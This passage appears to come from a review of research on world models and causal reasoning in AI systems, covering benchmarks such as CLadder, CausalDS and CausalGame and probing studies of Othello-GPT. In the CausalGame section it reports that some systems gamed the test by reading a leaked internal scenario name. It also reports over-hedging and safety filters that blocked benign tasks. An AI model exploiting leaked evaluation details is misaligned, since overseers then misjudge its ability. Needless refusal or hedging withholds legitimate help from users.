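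The size of the table required is a reason to think that a capable agent doesn't use one, as with language models and Block's lookup machine. If there are 20 variables that can each be 0 or 1, each has four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or reverse it). That makes about a trillion (4²⁰) combinations, even before mixing them. A causal model in which no variable has more than three direct causes needs at most 160 probabilities. But this argument isn't part of the theorem, and it doesn't show whether the agent uses a causal model instead of a table. We would have to examine its internal states to find out.

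The theorems also don't show that anything in the agent is about rivers or gates. We supplied those names, as we did with the equation-solver described earlier, and the same guesses would be right in a game about a loose wire and a lamp with the same probabilities. On a theory that ties content to function, an agent that learned from real floods might have states about floods, but this would be because of how the agent learned and what its states do, and the theorems cover neither.

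*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't fully observe their environment. The extended theorem applies even to an agent that receives the same observation everywhere. In the test that reveals the probabilities, such an agent only has to choose the right button and then move at random, since it will eventually have tried every action in every state. It may achieve its goal without ever being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that it happens because the theorem defines goals by the real state of the environment. If we defined them by the agent's observations instead, this agent could be perfect while knowing nothing about its environment.

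Some researchers use "model" in a sense that makes its presence partly a matter of interpretation. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version. If an agent keeps something within a target range, as a thermostat does with temperature, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's states as beliefs about its environment that change in response to what it senses. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer attributes this model to the agent, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, and that the model may be trivial. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*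 (Zhu, 2026) likewise says that "world model" is still an ambiguous term, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

### Does any real system meet the conditions?

No AI system is known to make nearly the best decisions under every local intervention on a realistic environment. Even simple agents fall short of the 2025 theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about these agents, but the researchers' method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests the conditions may be stricter than necessary, though the test used only one small environment.

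*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some of this failure is unavoidable for any imperfect agent whose next action depends only on its goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal long enough that the agent fails more often than that. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth. But that theorem guarantees a precise model only for agents that remain competent at great depth, so it can't guarantee one of unlimited precision for an agent like this.

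Lu and colleagues ask which parts of its environment an agent has accurate information about. In a simulated maze of 625 cells, they compared the probabilities implied by an agent's choices with the true ones. They put a key and a door where these probabilities matched, and a pen and some paper where they didn't. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when its task was to write on the paper, it often went round in circles. The method works only where the tester already knows the true probabilities. Where an agent performs badly, we can't tell from its choices whether it has poor information or plans badly with good information.

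For actual systems, the 2024 theorem may be most useful in reverse. If a system lacks information about a cause that matters to its task, there must be some intervention under which it makes a worse decision than it could have. That intervention can be easy to miss. The agent that knew nothing about the gate's effect makes a worse decision only when q is between 0.167 and 0.286 with the gate open, or between 0.286 and 0.375 with it closed. A tester who chose q and the gate's position at random would see the agent make a worse decision in only about one trial in ten.

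## How well do current systems reason about causes, and what do the tests measure?

In 2023, language models did only slightly better than chance on CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of formal causal reasoning. The best models of 2026 get more than 90% of its questions right. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this rise probably has little to do with causal reasoning.

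### How CLadder writes its questions

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 as a program that writes questions, which lets testers produce ones that no model has seen. The program chooses a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten types of question, which between them cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. It works out the answer, which is always yes or no, and uses templates to turn everything into English. A made-up item in this form might read:

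> Fertiliser has a direct effect on the number of worms and on the harvest. The number of worms has a direct effect on the harvest. For fields without fertiliser, the probability of a good harvest is 35%. For fields with fertiliser, it is 62%. Will using fertiliser increase the chance of a good harvest?

The first two sentences give the graph. Nothing in it affects both fertiliser use and the harvest, so there is no back-door path. The gap between 35% and 62% is therefore the effect of the fertiliser, and the answer is yes. If richer farmers used more fertiliser and owned better land, one would have to adjust for wealth before answering.

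Clarke and colleagues used the program to write 9,866 new questions and gave them to several generations of OpenAI's models. They tested some models both with and without "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers.

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | |
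| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

### Shortcuts in the questions

A reader can take a shortcut on the fertiliser question by comparing its first two numbers. The second is larger and the question says "increase", so the answer is yes. Clarke and colleagues found that this comparison correctly answers nearly all of CLadder's questions about average effects. This includes some questions that supply as many as seven probabilities, where a reader can ignore the graph and the other five numbers.

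They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input was a list of surface features, such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether the text contained phrases like "more likely" or "instead of". The classifier got 87% of the questions right, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without reasoning.

Language models can learn these patterns too. Four open models that had probably never seen CLadder's data scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 of its questions with answers, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. OpenAI's models may have had similar training, because copies of CLadder's questions have been on the web since 2023 and more than 20 other evaluations have used them.

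Deleting the background statement, the causal graph or both from the questions lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although without the graph nobody can know whether a comparison is confounded. Deleting the first probability, the second, or all of them lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely using superficial patterns learned from CLadder data.

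### A good reasoner who has to guess

Suppose an epidemiologist sees the fertiliser question without its first two sentences. She can't tell whether wealth or anything else confounds the comparison, but if she has to answer yes or no, "yes" is the better guess, and in CLadder that sort of guess is nearly always right. She would lose only a few points over the whole test, just as the models did. We should therefore expect a small drop both from a model that always uses the shortcut and from one that reasons properly when it can and otherwise falls back on the shortcut.

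We also shouldn't expect scores to fall to 50% when the numbers are missing, although Clarke and colleagues do. One type of CLadder question concerns graphs in which two causes share an effect, such as talent and good looks both helping an actor get parts. If the question is whether one cause affects the other, the answer follows from the graph, and the program computes it without using the probability. On other questions, the epidemiologist could guess from what she knows about crops.

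The deletions show that CLadder's questions contain shortcuts and that models can exploit what remains of a question after part of it is removed, but they don't show how models answer the complete question. Testing that requires questions on which the shortcut and the correct method give different answers. The drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues is one, because a model that only compared the two survival rates would recommend a harmful drug.

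The study's own results by question type come close to a test of this kind, and they count against its conclusion. Surface features didn't help the random forest at all with deterministic counterfactuals, in which causes always produce their effects. But the forest correctly answered every question about two causes with a shared effect, where the wording alone determines the answer.

| | Deterministic counterfactuals | Two causes with a shared effect |
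|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 48.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 88.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.0% | 94.5% |

Two of the three models did worst where the pattern in CLadder's wording is simplest, although they should have done best there if their scores came from such patterns. All three also did well where the forest did no better than chance. This doesn't prove that the models reasoned, because a language model might have found patterns in the counterfactuals that were too subtle for the forest. GPT-5.5 also scored 95.2% on a set of CLadder questions whose causal relations contradict common sense, so general knowledge about crops or medicine can't explain its performance.

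Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 15 points. Working through a problem in text helps a lot with calculations that have several steps, and should matter less for recognising that a question says "increase". The gain therefore suggests that the model was calculating and not just matching keywords, but it doesn't prove it, since a model could also use the extra text to apply a shortcut more carefully.

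The best evidence against the models comes from an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, whose results forced guessing can't explain. They gave GPT-5.2 each question 100 times, then 100 more times with one token removed. It always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time before any token was removed. Both questions concern how common something is overall, so neither involves an intervention. These results are probably from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, because with reasoning it got 99% of such questions right. They show that its quick answers are unreliable, but not that it was relying on CLadder's shortcuts.

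### CounterBench

If models can reason about causes, they should also do well on other tests with the same kind of question. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about things with invented names like "Ziklo". In a simple one, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, and the question is whether Y would occur without X. Half the correct answers are yes. Two doctoral students who specialise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

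Clarke and colleagues report that OpenAI's models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on these questions, no better than a coin toss, and take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models on the same benchmark and got scores from 76.7% to 85.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% in the first study (50.3% with reasoning) and 83.6% in the second. This difference of more than 30 points must come from how the researchers ran the test.

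Clarke and colleagues used what they call a one-word prompt. The original CounterBench results show that the prompt can greatly affect scores. With the same weights, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with ordinary instructions, 75.8% when instructed to extract the causal graph and formalise the question, and 89.4% when also instructed to trace the consequences step by step and check them. Several other models scored exactly 50% on most types of question because they gave the same answer every time, so a score at chance can mean that a model's answers hardly depended on the questions.

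The short prompt can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 did no better when it could reason before giving its one-word answer. The models may also interpret the questions differently from the people who wrote them. CounterBench says that X causes V1 without saying that nothing else does. Someone who takes this literally may think V1 could occur without X, and will then disagree with many of the official answers. Until somebody tests this possibility, the near-chance scores are weak evidence about what the models can do.

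Even if we accept these scores, they don't fit the theory that the models learned CLadder's shortcuts. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. The four open models also improved after training on CLadder, in one case from 50.4% to 71.5%. Training on CLadder therefore helps with CounterBench, so OpenAI's models should have benefited too if they had learned the same patterns. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models don't seem to rely on the same features as the forest. The forest's score also means that CounterBench has surface clues of its own, despite its invented names.

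A high score on CLadder is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than it seemed in 2023, since a program with no causal model can get 87%. The study doesn't establish that the models got their scores the same way as that program, but it is still right to recommend that researchers always compare a language model with a simple classifier trained on the same data.

### When the right answer is that nobody can tell

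Both benchmarks require a yes-or-no answer. In real research, the data and assumptions often aren't enough to determine the answer, and part of understanding causes is recognizing those cases.

The Corr2Cause benchmark, from 2024, tests whether a model can work out what causes what from a set of correlations. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) cites models' low scores on it as a sign that correlations alone don't determine the direction of a cause. That is often true, as with the two coins described earlier, but some patterns of correlation do determine the direction. Suppose A and B are uncorrelated and both correlate with C. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel out, then C must be an effect of both A and B. A good reasoner has to distinguish this case from the coins, so a good test needs both kinds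 of case and must give credit for answering "can't tell" when the correlations don't determine the direction.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) presents a test along these lines. A program creates a new structural causal model, generates data from it, and has a language model write a story that matches the causal graph. The system under test gets the story and the data, and can write and run its own code but has no internet access. If the graph doesn't identify the effect, the correct answer is to abstain. Abstaining when the effect is identifiable counts as a failure, so a system can't do well by always abstaining.

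In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields. How easily water passes through the soil affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose to erosion, but nobody has measured it. The question is which variables one must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The subsidy is what researchers call an instrument, because it affects erosion only through irrigation. But it can only be used to estimate the effect on farms where it changed the farmer's decision, and those farms may not be typical. Without further assumptions, the average effect over all farms isn't identifiable. The most common reasoning error in the study was claiming that an effect is identifiable when it isn't, usually because of an instrument.

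Leban and colleagues gave twelve systems two exams, three times each. The "realistic" exam had 100 tasks, with a mix of problems based on real datasets, and the hard exam had 200. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, which include the decision whether to abstain, the results were:

| System | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
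| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Fable 5.1's lower score on the easier exam comes at least partly from safety filters that blocked some of the tasks. Leban and colleagues removed stories that triggered these filters before putting together the hard exam.

The realistic exam had only 34 tasks of this kind, so GPT-6 Astra's score amounts to about one miss per run. It got 32 of the 34 right all three times. Even so, these are the most impressive results in this section, because the shortcuts that work on CLadder would help little here. The numbers are in a data file rather than the question, every causal model is new, and the systems' answers hardly changed when the researchers gave the same causal structure a different story. A system that only repeated causal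 facts from its training data could not tell which effects were identifiable.

All twelve systems could read the causal graph off the story almost perfectly, but they differed in how they used it. Some that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. All twelve were also overconfident about their estimates. The ranges they gave should have contained the true effect 95% of the time, but did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the range was too narrow. These misses were GPT-6 Astra's main weakness on the hard exam, where it came fourth because GLM 5.3, Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave better numerical answers from noisy measurements.

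CausalDS may become less informative. Its code is public, as CLadder's is, and so are the answers to the realistic exam. Future models could train on CausalDS's output and learn, for instance, that a story that mentions a subsidy usually calls for abstaining. The test also can't distinguish a system that understands why an instrument isn't enough from one that has learned the rule from a textbook. Under the working definition, either system has some causal understanding if it applies the rule correctly to new cases.

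Models can also abstain too often. Chang tested models on 454 short cases written by experts. On the counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 answered "it depends" 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 hedged less and did better when a second program sent back answers that didn't follow from the model's own reasoning. Chang infers that the model often had the causal knowledge but failed to commit to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims about associations. A single accuracy score would not show whether a model was too cautious or too ready to agree.

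### Succeeding without being able to explain

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has systems run their own experiments. The system designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches to test its designs, then submits a final design and a short report explaining it. The final score is the share of 1,000 drones that survive.

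The game contains traps, including one family of scenarios in which a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. The system can inspect only the drones that come back, and most of those have damaged antennas. Protecting the antenna better, which is the obvious response, gets more drones shot down.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, averaged 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs achieve between 78% and 85%. Submitting the initial design unchanged gave 49.0%, and choosing a design at random gave 52.0%. The reports were much worse than the designs. Other language models graded them and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. In the antenna scenarios, better designs tended to come with better explanations. In the other family of scenarios, only two attempts reached the best survival rates, and neither report explained why the design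 worked.

These results show that a system can find a decent design by trial and error. They less clearly support the paper's claim that "none demonstrates reliable causal thinking", because a short report may leave out things the system worked out, and the three grading models agreed only moderately about the causal criteria. The systems' actions are better evidence than their reports. In about 10% of antenna sessions, a system tried a suitably weak antenna and then went back to a strong one for its final design, which it would have had no reason to do if it understood the trap.

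Chance makes even this harder to interpret. If a system divides its 200 drones equally between ten batches, it tests each design on 20 drones. A design with a true survival rate of 80% will lose six or more of its 20 drones about one time in five, so its rate will appear to be 70% or less. In one session, Opus 4.5 tried the right antenna setting, saw 70% survive and moved on. The researchers calculated the best designs from the complete causal model, which no player has, so part of the gap between 68% and the optimum comes from having to learn from a small sample. To say how much, we would need to know how well a good human scientist does with the same 200 drones.

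In early runs, some systems got around the causal problem because the program they used to play the game revealed the scenario's internal name. One system read the name "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift" and concluded that conditions would change before the final evaluation. When systems mentioned the name in their reports, their drones' survival was on average 18.5 points higher than after the researchers hid it. The published scores come from the corrected version. Without the reports, the researchers might have thought these successes came from good experiments, which is a strong argument for asking systems to explain themselves even if the explanations are hard to grade.

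A model can also score poorly on an explanation for reasons unrelated to causal reasoning. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) asked eight open models about photographs, for example what would happen to the umbrellas on a beach in a strong wind. The models' ordinary answers mostly scored between 6 and 8 out of 10. When the models first had to write out a causal chain with arrows, from wind to force to toppling umbrellas, seven of the eight scored below 2.5 on the chain. But many of the chains were blank or malformed, so the low scores may reflect trouble with the format instead of a failure to understand causes.

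### Questions with no single right answer

WhatIfBench, the main subject of the paper by Wang and colleagues, consists of 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Many come from websites about alternative history or strange scientific scenarios, and none has an official answer. GPT-5.4 breaks each response into a graph of claims and checks whether the text supports each causal link. It also grades the response against a list of points that a good answer to that question should cover. The final score is the average of these two assessments.

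GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. Models also reverted to real-world assumptions, writing as if smartphones existed when the scenario excluded them.

The grading seems fairly consistent. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.83 with human graders' scores, compared with 0.94 between human graders. A response that only restated the question got 6%. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a grader, ranked the six models in the same order, which suggests that GPT-5.4 did not favour its own family.

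It is less clear what the WhatIfBench scores measure. The first half of the score depends on whether the response states a causal link clearly, which it can do even when the link is false. A historian writing for other historians might lose points for skipping steps that her readers could supply. No human scores are available for comparison. The models' ranking on WhatIfBench also has a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on a general index of AI ability. Perhaps models that are better in general are also better at this kind of causal reasoning, or perhaps the test mostly rewards thorough, well-organised writing. But scores on CausalGame correlate only weakly with other benchmarks, which suggests that the two tests measure different things even though both are supposed to test causal reasoning.

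### Comparing models with people

Psychologists use a machine to study how people discover causes. It lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it, and the participant has to find out which objects are blickets. The machine can follow an "any" rule, where one blicket is enough to light it, or an "all" rule, where every blicket must be there. Adults who only watch a demonstration tend to assume the "any" rule, while young children learn either rule when the evidence supports it.

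Early language models did very poorly on tests of causal reasoning. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that LaMDA, a Google model, largely failed to keep track of the evidence and often replied with irrelevant web links. The paper suggests that this kind of learning might require exploring the real world and couldn't come from language alone. By 2025, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), language models could reliably discover "any" rules but still failed on "all" rules, much like adults.

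*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to adults and six models, renaming the blickets "nexioms" so that neither group would recognise the experiment. Two of the four objects were nexioms, and participants could test any combination as often as they liked before answering. The table shows how many identified both the rule and the nexioms.

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
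|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues say the models still lag behind the top human explorers on "all" rules, but they picked those humans from among the people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. A better reason for caution is that GPT-5's 24 trials per rule are less informative than results from 24 different people. The trials were six arrangements of the nexioms, each repeated four times, with settings that minimize variation in a model's answers.

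GPT-5 couldn't have memorised its answers, because they depended on which objects were nexioms in that trial. It had to choose tests and draw conclusions from them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a system can't learn to do this from language. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may well do better.

The experiment also included adults who couldn't run their own tests. Some watched another participant's tests, and 45% of them found the right objects under the "all" rule, compared with 69% of those who ran their own. Others proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. People evidently learn best when they see the result of the test they have just proposed. A language model might not need this as much, since it can reread every earlier result.

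Neither people nor models were very efficient. Under the "all" rule, the adults who succeeded ran 11.2 tests on average and GPT-5 ran 10.4. Eight tests are always enough if each object is tested alone and then each is left out in turn while the other three are tested together. Under the "any" rule, each of the two nexioms will light the machine alone. Under the "all" rule, no single object will light it, and it will stay dark whenever a nexiom is left out. A short program could follow this procedure and get a perfect score, but it would be useless on a machine that worked in any other way. Researchers could test whether GPT-5 is more flexible than that program by giving it a machine whose rule it had no reason to expect, such as one that lights up only when exactly one nexiom is present.

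## What do a network's internal states track, and does the network use them?

GPT-5 identified the nexioms more often than the average adult, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether anything inside it kept track of which objects were nexioms. Researchers with access to a network can check this more directly than a psychologist can with a person, because they can record every number in the network as it runs, change any of them, and run it again.

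### Probes and activation edits

As a transformer processes a text, every layer produces a vector for each token. Suppose researchers want to know whether these vectors carry information about whether it is raining in a story. They can build a probe in four steps:

1. Run the network on thousands of stories and save one layer's vector at the end of each, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).
2. Label each story "raining" or "dry".
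3. Using most of the stories, find weights w₁ to wₙ that make the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ high for rainy stories and low for dry ones.
4. Check whether the same sum separates the remaining stories.

If it does, the vectors carry information about rain in the stories, as the information condition requires. Researchers prefer simple probes, such as this linear probe, because a powerful probe might itself compute the answer from whatever information about the words remains in the vector.

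A probe finds an association inside the network, which doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test the use condition, researchers intervene by editing the network's activity. While the network processes a story set in dry weather, they pause it between layers, add a multiple of w to the vector so that the probe reads "raining", and let the remaining layers run. If the network uses this information, "umbrella" should become a more likely next word. A big enough edit in any direction will disturb the output, so the researchers need to predict a specific effect and compare the result with that of random edits of the same size.

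Another test looks for misrepresentation. Suppose the network has a character sunbathe in a downpour. If the probe read "dry" just before this mistake, the researchers change the state's value to "raining". If the mistake then disappears, it came from the wrong value in this state and not from, say, a failure to connect rain with staying indoors. Similarly, when the frog snaps at a bee, its tongue works properly but the state that guides it has the wrong value.

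Causal abstraction extends this approach from one state to a whole calculation. Suppose a network can add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then computes the answer as S + c. She runs it on 4 + 5 + 6 and copies the activity she thinks holds S into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If she is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12, instead of 6 or 15, the correct answers to the two sums. If such swaps give the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, her two equations are a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler structural causal model that correctly describes what causes what inside it. The result depends on her rule for locating S, because a complicated enough rule might seem to find S in almost any network.

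### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied probes and edits to a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed many times during the game.

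Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the test games.

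They then built probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a network with random weights. A probe that was itself a small neural network got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, but did no better than about 26% on the random network.

The researchers took 1,000 positions and changed the network's internal activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's ten most likely predictions and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Predictions that ignored the edit would have contained 2.68 errors on average, but the actual predictions contained 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, so the network can't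 have learned what to do there from games that reached it. Its predictions in those cases contained 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 if they had ignored the edit.

Linear probes did badly even though the network evidently used the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the probes had been trained to predict whether each disc was black or white, while the network tracks whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. This is an XOR relation, like the ones in the coin examples, and a weighted sum can't compute XOR. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, the probes got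 up to 99.6% of squares right.

This also made edits simpler. Adding one vector to the activity at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, and it reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

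Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in a layer before the whole board becomes readable. They suggest that it uses simpler methods late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the representation and the simpler methods.

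### Rules for small parts of the board

Knowing that a network uses a board state doesn't tell us how it works that state out. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding about a single neuron. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees predicted activity well for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

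They checked the rules by switching neurons off. For example, a move to H3 might be legal because of discs along a diagonal or because of discs along a row. Switching off the neurons for the diagonal should affect the move only when the diagonal makes it legal. With squares near the centre excluded, switching neurons off cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where the neurons' pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of cases where another pattern did. The difference supports the rules, but the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must also have other ways of recognising legal moves.

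Othello-GPT could have a world model even if it works through a collection of local rules. Othello's own rules are local, since whether a move is legal depends on the discs along particular lines, and a careful human player would also check those lines one by one. The network has a state for each square and uses it, which is what matters for the question of content, and local rules can produce and use such states. The difference between local rules and a general method matters more for the question of understanding. A general method for tracing lines would work on a 10 × 10 board, but a rule about A4, B4 and C4 wouldn't apply to squares outside the original board.

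### Baselines, mixed rules and illegal moves

A network with random weights is a weak standard of comparison for a probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with the best prediction one can make from simple facts about the input, without using the network at all. In Othello, these facts include which player placed each disc but not which discs later changed colour. A predictor that uses only these facts gets 80% of squares right. Garg then calculates

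share of the gap recovered = (probe's score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The list of moves fully determines the board, so the best possible score is 1. A linear probe for black, white and empty scores 0.74, which is below the stricter baseline of 0.80, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks discs changing colour. As a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, its result is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3. The linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" recovers 92% of that gap, so Nanda and colleagues' result holds up against the stricter baseline.

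*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on a mix of games played under two sets of rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's internal board state in this variant nearly as well as a probe trained on the variant, so the network uses much the same states for both games.

Another variant keeps the same rules but shuffles the names of the squares. The directions that the probes found for the two versions looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of about 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. Rotating one set of directions to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. When the researchers gave a network an ordinary game and rotated its activity partway through, it predicted the right moves under the shuffled names. The network's board states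 therefore aren't tied to particular tokens.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for traces of the game's rules in the network's activity. Linear probes could tell apart three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. A simpler measure, based only on how far the activity moves from one turn to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They leave causal tests for later work, so these results show that the activity carries information about broken rules but not that the network uses it.

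Experiments with chess show why it matters whether a network uses the information in its internal states. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves. On test games, the networks with the most training data predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. But an opponent that always made the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply got one in nearly every game against most of the 24 networks.

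If these mistakes came from a wrong board state, the illegal replies should have been legal on the board the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity checked this in games where the opponent tried to confuse the probe. For the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of the illegal replies were legal on the probe's board, so that board was usually more accurate than the network's move suggested. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state they extracted plays no causal role in most of their networks. However, their probes read only the last layer, and a network might use the board only in earlier layers.

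### Does a network that learned taxi routes have a map?

Predicting legal moves can be easy even for a system that knows nothing about the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. The players keep going until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random is right in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore tested longer sequences of moves in two ways:

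- **Compression.** If two sequences lead to the same position, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** If two sequences lead to different positions, it should accept continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from slightly varied ones, and some from random walks. The networks' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the networks' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. The networks' route-finding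 also broke down when they were forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network trained on random walks, the most accurate of these, and found a much better internal map than its routes suggested. Probes identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network also represented streets, the researchers inserted the vector for one intersection, gave the network a turn as input, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

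The researchers also edited the taxi's position to an intersection next to its destination, and the network then made the correct turn to reach it. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though one success per intersection is a low standard. A separate state tracked the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that state, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

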